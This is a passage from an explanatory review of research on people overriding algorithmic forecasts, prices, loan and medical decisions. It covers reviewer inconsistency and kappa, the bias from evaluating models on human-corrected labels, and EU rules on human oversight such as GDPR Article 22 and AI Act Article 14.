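In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025), Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele found that human changes to demand forecasts raised profit by 4.92% on average at a chain of spare-parts shops. An algorithm used the forecasts to decide how much stock to hold, and it still made that decision when buyers changed a forecast. The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 buyers, and compared products whose forecasts buyers could change with products for which the process was fully automatic.

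Human changes again improved forecasts most for new products. Across the 521 products in their growth stage, the average squared error of the forecasts was 5.98 under automation and 2.35 with human changes. For established products, it was about 2.25 either way.

The top tenth of products by the previous year's gross margin accounted for two-thirds of the extra profit from the buyers' changes, and the top fifth for nearly all of it. On some of the products that earned less, the changes lowered profit. The gains were concentrated partly because a given improvement in accuracy is worth more on a profitable product, and partly because the buyers improved accuracy only for the more profitable half. They changed forecasts for about 80% of established products in both halves, so their effort on the less profitable half did no good.

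Kesavan and colleagues also work out when a change reduces error. Let ε be the error in the algorithm's forecast and η the amount the buyer adds to it. Leaving aside any constant bias, the variance of the error after the change is

var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η).

Any change a buyer makes adds its own variance, var(η), so it reduces the variance of the forecast error only if it offsets enough of the algorithm's error, with cov(ε, η) below −½var(η). A buyer with real private information can still make forecasts worse if the changes are erratic enough. In the experiment, var(η) was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065, well below the threshold of −1,181, and the variance of the error fell by 1,768. These figures also imply that the buyers' changes were nearly the right size, since shrinking every change by the ideal amount, 13%, would have reduced the variance by only about another 37.

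Changing the forecast may be a good way for buyers to use what they know. A supplier can tell a buyer that a new brake part is selling quickly, but not which of several thousand shops should stock it. If the buyer raises the forecast, the algorithm can combine this information with each shop's data. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* similarly argues for asking people only for information the model lacks.

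However, the two experiments cannot settle this because they differ in more than the point at which people intervened. The software in the 2020 experiment proposed parts to drop, while the software in the 2025 experiment set stock levels from a forecast. Nobody has yet tried both forms of intervention on the same products.

### Discounts at Zalando

The online fashion retailer Zalando uses an algorithm to set each product's discount in each country. Managers who specialise in one part of the range, such as men's outdoor clothing, can replace the algorithm's discount with a larger one, which must be the same in every country. At the time of the study, these overrides covered about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

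Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, report two experiments in which the company blocked overrides for randomly chosen groups of products. They ranked the overrides beforehand by comparing the profit margin the software predicted at the manager's price with the margin it predicted at its own price. To limit the risk to the business, a 15-day pilot included only the worse-ranked half. The main experiment lasted 13 days and covered the whole range, about 650,000 products.

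| Overrides blocked | Change in sales | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, worse-ranked half | −65% | +237% |
| Main experiment, all | −39% | −13% (not significant) |
| Main experiment, worse-ranked half | −27% | +11% (not significant) |
| Main experiment, better-ranked half | −50% | −32% |

The 237% figure is a poor measure of the benefit because the discounted products in the pilot were making almost no profit overall, so even a small gain would be a large percentage. In the closest comparison, the worse-ranked half in the main experiment, the gain was 11%, with a margin of error that includes zero. The loss from blocking the better half is clearer. Neither blocking nor accepting every override was the best policy.

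Two weeks is also a short time to judge a discount. Managers often cut prices to clear stock that is selling badly, and the cost of unsold winter boots does not appear until spring. The experiments may therefore make the managers' discounts look worse than they were.

Surprisingly, the software could identify which corrections to its own prices were good, which should have been impossible if the managers were using private information. Huelden and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm works within safety limits, such as a maximum weekly price change, which managers can exceed. A good override may therefore be a price that the software's predictions supported but its limits ruled out. If so, the managers' freedom to exceed the limits mattered as much as their knowledge, and the company could get some of the same benefit by loosening the limits.

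Zalando has since handed more of this work to software. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026) reports 23 experiments during sales campaigns in 2023 and 2024 that compared a new algorithm with the older system plus managers' changes. The new algorithm made about 6% more profit (95% interval 0.8% to 11%). The company changed the algorithm and removed the manual changes at the same time, so the tests cannot show how much each contributed. People still decide how to weigh revenue during the sale against later profit, and the software requires this weighting to set prices.

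### Hotel managers who seldom act

Hotel managers in another study adjusted prices too little. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) analysed millions of price recommendations to nine hotels. For a given room type and arrival date, managers changed the price about once a month, while the recommendation changed four times as often. When managers did change a price, they copied the recommendation 84% of the time. When they set a price by hand, they moved it by an average of 0.72% for each 1% change in the recommendation.

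Garcia and colleagues argue that the figure of 0.72, which looks like distrust, partly reflects a sensible response to exaggeration. The firm that supplies the recommendations wants managers to update more often, so it has a reason to make its algorithm overstate how far the price should move. A manager who knows this will give the advice less weight. The researchers estimate that the recommended changes are about 1.2 times as large as they should be.

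Their model implies that the managers' pricing reduced losses from wrong prices by only 1–2% compared with never changing a price, while letting the algorithm set prices would reduce them by 4–36%, depending on the hotel. About 80% of that gain would come from changing prices more often. These estimates come from a model, not an experiment, and depend on its assumptions about why managers delay. But the difference in how often prices and recommendations change is clear in the raw data, and a system that waits for a busy person's approval will be slow even if that person has excellent judgement.

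Overwork had a different effect at the fashion chain Zara, where most managers departed from the recommended prices more often when they had too many to check, the business school IESE reports. The managers who overrode prices most often moved closer to the recommendations when they got clearer feedback on the revenue they had earned. Overworked managers may do whatever is easiest, which for a hotel manager is leaving the old price in place and for a shop manager could be applying a familiar rule of thumb.

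### Salespeople and a model of themselves

An American metals retailer tested pricing models that had less information than its salespeople, who set a price for each order, often after talking to the client. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, built a separate model of each salesperson by fitting that person's past prices to facts such as the cost of the metal, the size of the order and the client's identity. The models were not given data on which prices had been profitable, so they could only reproduce each salesperson's usual pricing, including any habitual mistakes.

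Over eight working days, the company received more than 2,000 requests for quotes. For a random selection of them, salespeople chose a price, then saw their own model's price and could revise their choice. Profit on those quotes was 11% higher than on the rest.

Since the model had no information the salesperson lacked, the gain must have come from consistency. A salesperson may price differently after losing money that morning, or give too much weight to something a client said on the phone. Seeing their usual price pulls them back towards it.

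Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer then simulated other arrangements with a model of how clients respond to prices. Letting the pricing models set every price would have earned 4.9% more than the salespeople did. Sending each quote to either the salesperson or the model, whichever was likely to do better, would have earned 7.8% more than the salespeople did. That rule gave salespeople the complicated orders, such as those with many items or metal that needed processing. The 7.8% comes from a simulation, so it is not comparable with the 11%, which comes from an experiment.

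### Disagreement over loans

In the lending experiments in *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) found that evaluators and an algorithm made better decisions on loan applications together than either did alone. The experiments varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they saw an explanation of the algorithm's assessments.

In an interview with ASU News, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that the algorithm was already highly accurate, so evaluators were usually right to follow it. The improvement came from a few well-chosen overrides, and too much disagreement made decisions worse. The break-even ratio predicts this pattern for an accurate model.

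Evaluators chose best when the algorithm's output seemed inconsistent, for instance when the factors it highlighted conflicted. Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons did not greatly increase the number of overrides, but it made evaluators more selective about them. Evaluators could check these reasons against the application, unlike the random charts in the parole-board experiment.

Joint decisions mainly reduced refusals of good applicants, without significantly increasing bad loans. Wang and colleagues also found that general differences between how people and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but did not improve the results. Hiring evaluators whose decisions simply differ from the model's would therefore not be enough.

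*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that lends to small businesses. It found that loan officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they collected and used "soft" information, which is hard to record as data. They added less when they were mentally tired, distrusted algorithms or had interests that conflicted with the lender's. In an experiment at a European savings bank, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) found that giving a banker the final say over an AI's investment advice did not lower the quality of the advice. This offers some reassurance to a bank that must keep a person in charge, but it does not show that the banker improved the advice.

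### When overrides paid

The evidence is strongest for new products, where two randomised experiments gave consistent results. A company knows how long it has sold each product, so it could easily let buyers change forecasts for anything with less than a year of sales and ask for a good reason before they change the rest.

Known events, such as promotions, are also a good reason to adjust, but people have trouble judging the size of the change. Fahimnia and colleagues describe a study of a manufacturer whose managers often adjusted too far for promotions. By contrast, in an experiment they cite, forecasts were too low during promotions and too high in ordinary months, as would happen if people gave the model the same weight throughout. Showing people a forecast that already included the effect of the promotion nearly removed both biases and cut random error by 20%. When a company has records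 of enough past promotions, it should include promotions in the model and leave people to adjust for events without precedent, such as a strike at a supplier.

Large changes tended to improve forecasts in the four-company study, probably because planners had reasons for them. But size alone is a poor guide to whether a change will help. At the European grocer, large upward changes were common and often wrong, while large downward changes were rarer and more accurate. A stated reason may be a better guide than size, but the four companies' records of reasons were too poor for Fildes and Goodwin to test this. A company could test it by requiring planners to give reasons for their changes to a random half of its products.

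It is less clear whether people help when demand is unpredictable. Researchers writing in FM magazine found that managers improved stocking decisions for parts with volatile demand. *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment with about 1,900 retail products, in which people helped most with long-range forecasts under low uncertainty and least with short-range forecasts under high uncertainty. Volatile demand gives people an advantage only if they know what is driving it. For example, a manager who has heard that a part is prone to failure can anticipate a jump in sales that looks random in the data.

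Software is also beginning to use information that once reached only the planner. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes a language-model agent that revises a statistical forecast as a planner would. It can make only a restricted set of changes, and each needs supporting evidence. Such an agent can use a promotion calendar or a supplier's email, but not what a supplier told a buyer in person unless the buyer writes it down.

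## How consistent reviewers are and how well they judge themselves

Business records add up the effects of many corrections, so they can hide that two buyers would have changed the same forecast in opposite directions, or that one buyer would have changed it differently a week later. When buyers differ, the corrected forecast depends on who handles it, as a bail decision depends on the judge. Sending every forecast to the best buyer would remove those differences but would still leave that buyer's own inconsistency from day to day.

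### Measuring inconsistency

Researchers measure disagreement between reviewers by giving the same outputs to several people who cannot see one another's answers. They measure how consistent a single reviewer is by having that person review the same outputs again, after enough time to forget them.

An organisation needs to measure both how often reviewers contradict themselves and how often they contradict each other. Suppose two reviewers apply the same standard to yes-or-no cases, but each slips on a random 10% of them. When they review the same cases again, each will contradict their own earlier answer 18% of the time, and they will contradict each other just as often. If an audit finds that they disagree on 20% of cases, a meeting to agree on standards would hardly help, because slips cause nearly all the disagreement.

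Simple percentages also flatter reviewers who seldom override. Two people who each override 10% of outputs at random will agree on 82% of cases, mostly by both doing nothing. A statistic called kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two reviewers agree on 91% of cases and would agree on 82% by chance, kappa is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

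### How much reviewers disagree

In *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues asked nine radiologists to correct reports on 600 patients. Three reviewers checked each report without knowing whether a radiologist or an AI had written it.

The reviewers found fault with 369 sentences in the AI's drafts, including sentences they thought were missing. In 80% of these cases, only one of the three reviewers objected. For the reports by radiologists, the figure was 85%. Even reviewers who objected to the same sentence often corrected it differently. For example, when one AI draft gave the position of a catheter's tip, two radiologists changed it to different positions and the third left the sentence alone.

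If every objection was right and all errors were equally easy to spot, these figures would mean that each reviewer caught only about a fifth of the AI's errors. But many objections may have been mistaken or matters of taste. A later check provides some evidence of this. The three most senior radiologists re-examined every case that anyone had marked as containing a critical error, and the share of AI drafts judged to have such an error fell from 4.7% to 3.1%, while the share of radiologists' reports fell from 3.0% to 1.2%. The senior radiologists did not look at unmarked reports, so they could not find errors that all three reviewers had missed.

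Reviewers can agree more closely when they are given the same starting point. The systematic review *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software* describes a comparison in which 11 junior cancer doctors outlined the area to be treated in 19 lung-cancer patients, both by hand and with a model's help. According to *Evaluating deep learning auto-contouring for lung radiation therapy*, their outlines varied 30–35% less with the model.

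Three studies of medical images report agreement between readers as kappa. They use different versions of the statistic, so the rows are not comparable.

| Task | Kappa without AI | Kappa with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, HER2 score | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Throat biopsies | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Cleanliness of the bowel | 0.27 | 0.14 |

The figures for HER2, a protein used to guide treatment, come from *AI-Assisted Scoring Improves Interobserver Agreement in Breast Cancer Biomarker Evaluation*. A kappa of 1.00, or perfect agreement, does not show that the scores were right, because pathologists who all copied the software would also agree perfectly.

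In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) had eight pathologists read 115 throat slides with and without AI, at least two weeks apart. Two experts had already diagnosed the slides independently, so accuracy could be measured separately from agreement. With AI, the pathologists' accuracy in recognising invasive cancer rose from 90.2% to 92.7%.

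Pathologists using AI still missed the cancer in 35 of 312 readings. In 19 of those, the AI had missed it too, and all 19 involved the same six slides. For four of the six, pathologists had made the correct diagnosis when working alone. The AI made the group more accurate overall, but also more likely to make the same mistakes. It had given all six slides a low confidence score, which the less experienced pathologists did not take into account.

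In the bowel study, AI made readers less consistent. Lei, Gaya and colleagues (2025), in *Inter- and Intraobserver Variability in Bowel Preparation Scoring for Colon Capsule Endoscopy*, had readers score 25 videos from a swallowed camera for how clearly they showed the bowel wall. Between 8 and 24 weeks later, the same readers scored the videos again, working mainly from the six frames in each section that an AI had picked as the dirtiest. Scores fell by an average of 1.5 points out of 9. The experienced readers' two sets of scores matched well, but those of half the less experienced readers matched poorly or not at all.

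Inconsistency among some readers may partly explain that result, but they also saw different material the second time, and the dirtiest frames would lower anyone's score. The readers would have had to repeat the AI-assisted round to isolate the effect of inconsistency. The throat study has the same limitation, since each pathologist read the slides only once with AI. The best sign that inconsistency matters still comes from the metals retailer, where showing salespeople their own usual price raised profit by 11%.

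### Right on average, wrong in each case

Corrections can be right on average and still add error. Suppose a model estimates that a car repair will cost £1,000, and it actually costs £1,020. Four assessors review the estimate separately. One lowers it by £40, one leaves it alone, one raises it by £40 and one raises it by £80.

The four assessors' average change is +£20, which is exactly right. But the customer gets only one assessor's estimate, and the four estimates are wrong by £60, £20, £20 and £60. Their average error is £40, compared with £20 for the model.

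Corrections that are right on average reduce squared error only if their standard deviation is smaller than the error they are meant to remove. Here the standard deviation is about £45 and the error is £20. A company could average several assessors' figures, but it would need six assessors who make independent mistakes to do better than the model. If the model is always £20 too low, it is cheaper to add £20 to every estimate automatically.

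### Confidence without accuracy

Reviewers could avoid much of this harm if they knew which of their corrections were sound and made only those. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), tested how well people judge their own accuracy and a model's. They had 1,156 American online workers estimate the risk that defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial, and 732 estimate the risk that borrowers would default. Each worker judged 40 real past cases, and most also saw a model's estimate.

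In nearly every condition, people who saw the model's estimates predicted better than people who did not, but worse than the model alone. At the end, participants rated their confidence in their own decisions and the accuracy of the model. Green and Chen compared these ratings with actual performance. They also checked whether people gave the model more weight when its estimate turned out to be better.

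With two tasks and five ways of presenting the model, this made 30 tests. Only one gave the hoped-for result, when borrowers' files came with an explanation of the model's estimate. Eight showed the reverse. In two of the lending conditions, for example, the more confident participants made worse predictions. The other 21 tests showed no significant relationship.

Some of these tests were nearly impossible to pass. Everyone used the same model, so it seemed better or worse to different people only because they saw different cases. As in the Zurich experiment on maths scores, people often had no way to tell from the file which estimates would prove badly wrong. Luck over 40 cases would also weaken any real link between confidence and skill, but it should not make that link negative.

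Participants who gave their own estimate before seeing the model's made the most accurate final predictions. In the pretrial task, they closed 60% of the gap between unaided people and the model, compared with 46% for those who saw the model's estimate right away. Answering first worked better here than it did for the doctors who classified heart sounds. But it did not help participants judge themselves better, and this group produced three of the eight reversed results.

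Telling people the outcome after every case made their predictions worse. In the pretrial task, 43% of participants matched the model's estimate on the first case, but only about 26% did so on later ones. Many began predicting 0% or 100%, apparently because the outcomes they saw were always yes or no, although a single outcome cannot show whether an estimate of 30% was good.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 online workers to label the themes in quotations from community discussions, and showed some of them labels suggested by a language model. In the main experiment, those who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task than those who worked unaided. They did no better on questions that tested their understanding, although these were easy ones on which nearly everyone had agreed in an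 earlier trial.

In the Zurich experiment, people who could change the estimates were also more confident and less accurate. Schlicker's physicians, however, lost confidence as their AI got worse. People may feel surer of themselves when a model's output matches their own judgment, whether or not it is right, which would explain the results for both the physicians and the text labellers.

Green and Chen, and Schroeder and colleagues, asked about confidence only once, at the end, so little can be learned from their results about individual corrections. An organisation could learn more by asking reviewers to estimate the chance that each override is right. If overrides marked "80% sure" turn out to be right only half the time, the organisation knows how far to discount them.

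### Why experience may not cure it

Reviewers may never learn how good a model is, even after years of working with it. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) shows mathematically how this can happen. In the paper's setup, a doctor repeatedly decides whether to order a biopsy, with a recommendation from a machine that may be better or worse than the doctor. The doctor revises their opinion of the machine only when a biopsy shows whether the disease is present.

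The following figures are invented. One patient in ten has cancer, and the doctor orders a biopsy if the chance of cancer is at least 10%. The doctor judges 80% of patients correctly, whether they are sick or healthy. The better kind of machine judges 90% correctly, and the worse kind 70%. The doctor currently thinks there is a 40% chance that this machine is the better kind. One round goes as follows.

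1. The doctor sees nothing suspicious, but the machine recommends a biopsy.
2. Given the doctor's doubts, the machine should be right 78% of the time, slightly less often than the doctor. The two opinions nearly cancel out, and the chance of cancer comes to 9%.
3. Because 9% is below the threshold, the doctor overrides the machine and orders no biopsy.
4. No result comes back, so the doctor still sees a 40% chance that the machine is the better kind. This is so even if the patient has cancer and the machine was right.

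If the doctor had ordered the biopsy and it had found cancer, the 40% would have risen to 46%. If it had found nothing, the 40% would have dropped to 18%, because the worse machine raises three times as many false alarms as the better one.

The doctor's distrust doesn't have to be permanent. The doctor also orders biopsies on suspicion, and their results are a fair test of the machine. If the machine is the better kind, the doctor gradually comes to trust it and follow its advice.

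From then on, the doctor sees results only for patients the machine flags. Among 1,000 patients, the better machine flags 90 of the 100 who have cancer and 90 of the 900 who do not. Each false alarm lowers the doctor's trust far more than a correct alarm raises it, so trust falls again. The 810 healthy patients the machine correctly cleared would more than make up for this, but they have no biopsies, so the doctor does not count them. Eventually the doctor goes back to overriding, and the cycle starts again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that if the condition is rare enough (below about 33% with these figures), the doctor never settles on the right answer.

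If the condition is common, the doctor can come to trust the worse machine permanently. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 patients need treatment and the doctor treats only when fairly sure. The worse machine flags 490 of those 700, along with 90 patients who do not need treatment. Its record looks good to the doctor, who never finds out about the 210 patients it missed. Whether the doctor ends up trusting or rejecting this machine depends on chance.

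In the model, the doctor learns whether a machine is the better kind if she sees every outcome or draws the right conclusions from unverified cases. For instance, she might notice that a machine that seldom flags apparently healthy people is probably the better kind. A hospital could help by following up a random sample of patients who had no biopsy. But if doctors also overreact to a machine's mistakes, as McKinley's planners did, they can permanently reject the better machine.

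The argument is purely theoretical, and in practice a missed cancer is often discovered later. It applies best where not acting hides the outcome, as in lending. It cannot explain why demand planners, who see what sold every month, still make many changes that do not help. Knowing the outcomes is evidently not enough to prevent such changes unless someone also scores them.

### Corrections as training data

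An organisation can save its reviewers' corrections and use them to train the next model. In a large dataset, the scattered errors of many reviewers partly cancel out, but the new model learns the errors they share as part of the task. In the experiment with 2,784 online workers, for instance, most missed the errors that required knowledge of accounting rules to spot, so a model trained on their corrected tables would learn many of those errors as correct answers. Similarly, a hospital that used the pathologists' AI-assisted diagnoses of the six throat slides for training would teach the next model to miss the cancers that the present one misses.

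Using the corrected outputs to test a model causes a further problem, because every wrong output that a reviewer leaves alone counts as right. In the notation used earlier, the model's measured accuracy is

1 − s·e − f·(1 − e),

which is simply the share of its outputs that reviewers leave unchanged. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, and reviewers catch 40% of its errors and spoil 5% of its correct outputs. They change 12% of the outputs, so the model appears to be 88% accurate. If they approved everything, it would appear to be perfect.

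Schroeder and colleagues measured how seeing GPT-4's suggestions affects the labels people choose. Groups of five people labeled 200 quotations about vaccination and the pandemic in New York, choosing from 20 possible labels, and a label counted if at least three of the five chose it. Groups that had not seen GPT-4's suggestions chose 40% of the labels it suggested, compared with 81–87% for groups that had seen them.

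The researchers then scored the models against both sets of human labels using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises wrong and missing labels.

| Model | Score against unaided labels | Score against labels from people who saw its suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.79 |

Neither model had changed. GPT-4's suggestions also altered what the data seemed to show about New Yorkers. Unaided groups found 4 quotations in which people based their vaccine decisions on data, while groups that saw the suggestions found 19.

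The unaided labels are not ground truth either, because the task is subjective and some suggestions may have pointed people to themes they had overlooked. But the experiment shows that labels made with a model's suggestions cannot establish how good the model is. Checking the model against a second one would not establish this either, since GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with unaided people. The suggestions also did not save time. People took an average of 54 seconds per quotation without them and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, partly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were.

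Researchers use corrected labels as evidence that a model is reliable. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a language model's emotion labels for 40 texts. They agreed with the model, and with each other, 70–80% of the time. The researchers also tried a round with the model's labels hidden, but showed them again for the next 160 texts. Some of the agreement may therefore come from seeing the model's labels.

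*WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a safer procedure, in which annotators see the model's labels only after they have given their own. An expert then reviews the cases where the two disagree. The expert found some labels that annotators had missed, such as "vegetarian" for a speaker who complained that a dish did not look vegetarian. But reviewing disagreements cannot find mistakes that the annotator and the model both made. To find those, the expert would also have to check a random sample of cases where they agreed, without seeing either answer first.

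## Rules that require human review, and reports of how it works

Some laws require a person to take part in decisions, so an organisation cannot always remove its reviewers, even when it finds that they make a model's decisions worse. One set of detailed EU rules restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, and another governs the design of AI systems that people supervise.

### The right to have a person involved

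Article 22 of the EU's data-protection law, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. A law that authorises automation must contain its own safeguards.

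Human review takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", according to EU guidelines quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a guide from Spain's data-protection authority (AEPD). The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The AEPD adds that reviewers need training, freedom from pressure and enough time. It gives the example of someone who must check decisions on 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long, and would have to read 21 pages a minute.

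In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court also held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even when a person formally decides on the loan. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payments and whose scores banks use in loan decisions. The judges noted that a low score leads "in almost all cases" to a refusal, according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. They reasoned that companies could get round Article 22 if only the bank's final step counted as a decision.

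This test concerns how much influence the machine has. An accurate model leaves even a perfect reviewer little to change, so an outsider who sees only the totals could hardly tell that reviewer from one who approves nearly everything without reading it.

The wording of Article 22 may change. EDRi (2026), a digital-rights group, objects that under a European Commission proposal the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition but loosens the contract exception, so that a company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could also have made the decision. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Paypers' *EU Council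 backs GDPR change on AI data use* later reported that the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position, so the original wording still applied.

### Oversight of high-risk AI

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's official text as amended in July 2026, requires companies that supply high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The companies must enable those people to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

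For most systems, Article 14 does not require anyone to check every output. But for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if double confirmation would be disproportionate.

A second check stops more false matches but also rejects more true ones. Suppose each reviewer spots 60% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones, and their mistakes are independent. If either reviewer can reject a match, together they stop 84% of false matches and 19% of true ones. That is worthwhile if a false match could send an innocent person to jail. The second check helps less if both reviewers tend to misjudge the same faces.

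These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, names Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana as US states whose emerging frameworks for public agencies include human review. Spatola objects that policymakers tend to ask whether an official can intervene, not whether the official is in a position to notice a mistake. In Spatola's research, people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers, and were later worse at detecting even obvious errors.

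### Hearing objections and answering for decisions

The best argument for these rules rests partly on accuracy and partly on what an official can do for the person affected. Someone who has lost a benefit can tell an official that the record is wrong, and the official can investigate, explain the outcome and be held responsible if it is unjust. A language model can now record an objection and write out reasons, but no court or voter can hold it to account, so accountability is the hardest of these functions to automate.

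The argument is strongest where there is no independent standard of correctness. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the outcome of a legal procedure can only be assessed through another legal procedure. Nobody can look up the right sentence for a burglary, so a defendant has good reason to care whether someone with authority listened, as well as how accurately the risk of reoffending was predicted.

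This is a better argument for letting people appeal to a human than for having a human approve every decision. Appeals also help with accuracy, because the person affected often has private information and knows which cases deserve a second look. The earlier reviewer, who fixes 70% of errors but spoils 15% of correct outputs, lowered a model's accuracy from 90% to 83.5% by reviewing all 10,000 cases. If instead the reviewer sees only appeals, and half of the people with a wrong decision appeal along with 5% of those with a right one, the reviewer sees 500 wrong decisions and 450 right ones. Fixing 350 and spoiling about 68 raises the model's accuracy from 90% to 92.8%.

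An appeal system also has gaps. Nobody appeals against a mistake in their favour, and people who do not understand a decision, or are too ill or frightened to fight it, may not appeal either. An appeal can also come too late, for instance after a defendant has spent a month in jail. Review before a decision takes effect is easier to justify when a wrong decision does serious harm at once.

### Whether review makes machine decisions seem fairer

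People tend to see a judgment as less fair when a machine makes it. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 7,651 participants to test whether human review changes this (*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*). Participants rated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. According to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a seminar summary of the project, the researchers also varied whether the human judge's review was thorough or brief.

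Human review removed the gap between human and machine courts, even when the judge gave the case very little scrutiny. It removed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. According to the seminar summary, Black participants also saw less difference between human and machine courts in the first place. One possible reason is that they had less confidence in human judges, so a judge's review would reassure them less.

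Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. The warning follows from their result. If observers are as satisfied with a cursory review as with a careful one, a court gains no extra public approval by reviewing carefully, and that approval is not evidence that review works.

Two other experiments also suggest that people want a human involved. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, found that people rated decisions by AI judges as less fair than those by human judges, but viewed joint decisions by a human and an AI much like purely human ones. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, in *Fair governance with humans and machines*, asked about policing, school admissions and refugee placement. People gave the highest fairness scores to machine predictions with a high degree of human involvement, and the lowest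 to fully automated decisions. The amount of human involvement may therefore matter more in some settings than it did in the court experiments.

Participants in the court experiments were also assessing decisions about other people. A defendant has more at stake than they did, and may notice if the judge spends only two minutes on the file.

### What a duty of awareness can achieve

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the AI Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier believe that no earlier EU law explicitly named any. They doubt that the Act's duty on automation bias will have much effect as written, partly because it falls on the supplier rather than the organisation that uses the system. The supplier controls the screen and the instructions, but people's readiness to defer also depends on workload, training and working conditions, which the organisation controls. For example, a hospital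 could buy software with an excellent warning about automation bias and still give each doctor too many scans to read.

Another part of the Act requires the user organisation to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this should include making overseers aware of automation bias. They also argue that Article 14's call for effective oversight requires measures that make the bias less likely, not just a notice. This is a sensible reading, but a supplier could equally argue that "remain aware" requires only awareness. The physicians in Schlicker's study gave up correct answers when a failing AI disagreed with them. They needed evidence that the AI was failing more than a general warning.

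Enforcing the duty would also be difficult. One wrong decision seldom proves automation bias, since a careful reviewer can also be wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what reviewers knew about the bias and use time stamps to see how long reviewers spent on each case.

The right answer may itself be in dispute. In an example from Laux and Ruschemeier, a supplier of hiring software treats selections as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. The software picks four out of ten men and three out of ten women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the supplier's test, but a difference of one candidate is weak evidence of unfairness, and EU discrimination law sets no fixed percentage that would settle the matter. A reviewer who lets the result stand may therefore have deferred to the software or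 made a reasonable judgement.

The Act's focus on automation bias alone could also lead suppliers to encourage the opposite error. A supplier worried about fines might fill the screen with warnings about the output, so that reviewers reject more of it, including correct results. The extra mistakes would harm the organisation using the system and the people it makes decisions about. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted these mistakes in order to keep people in control. They would prefer the technical standards that support the Act to refer to current research on all the relevant biases, including algorithm aversion.

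An organisation that meets the AI Act's requirements may still break the data-protection rules. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude from the SCHUFA judgment that a decision can count as automated if the machine's output determined the result, even if the person making the decision knows about automation bias and has real power to decide otherwise.

### Critics of human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who also ran the 2019 experiments on risk estimates with Chen, examined 41 policies that require such oversight. He argued that people cannot provide the oversight most of these policies require, and that the policies make matters worse by giving agencies a reason to adopt faulty tools and someone else to blame when the tools fail.

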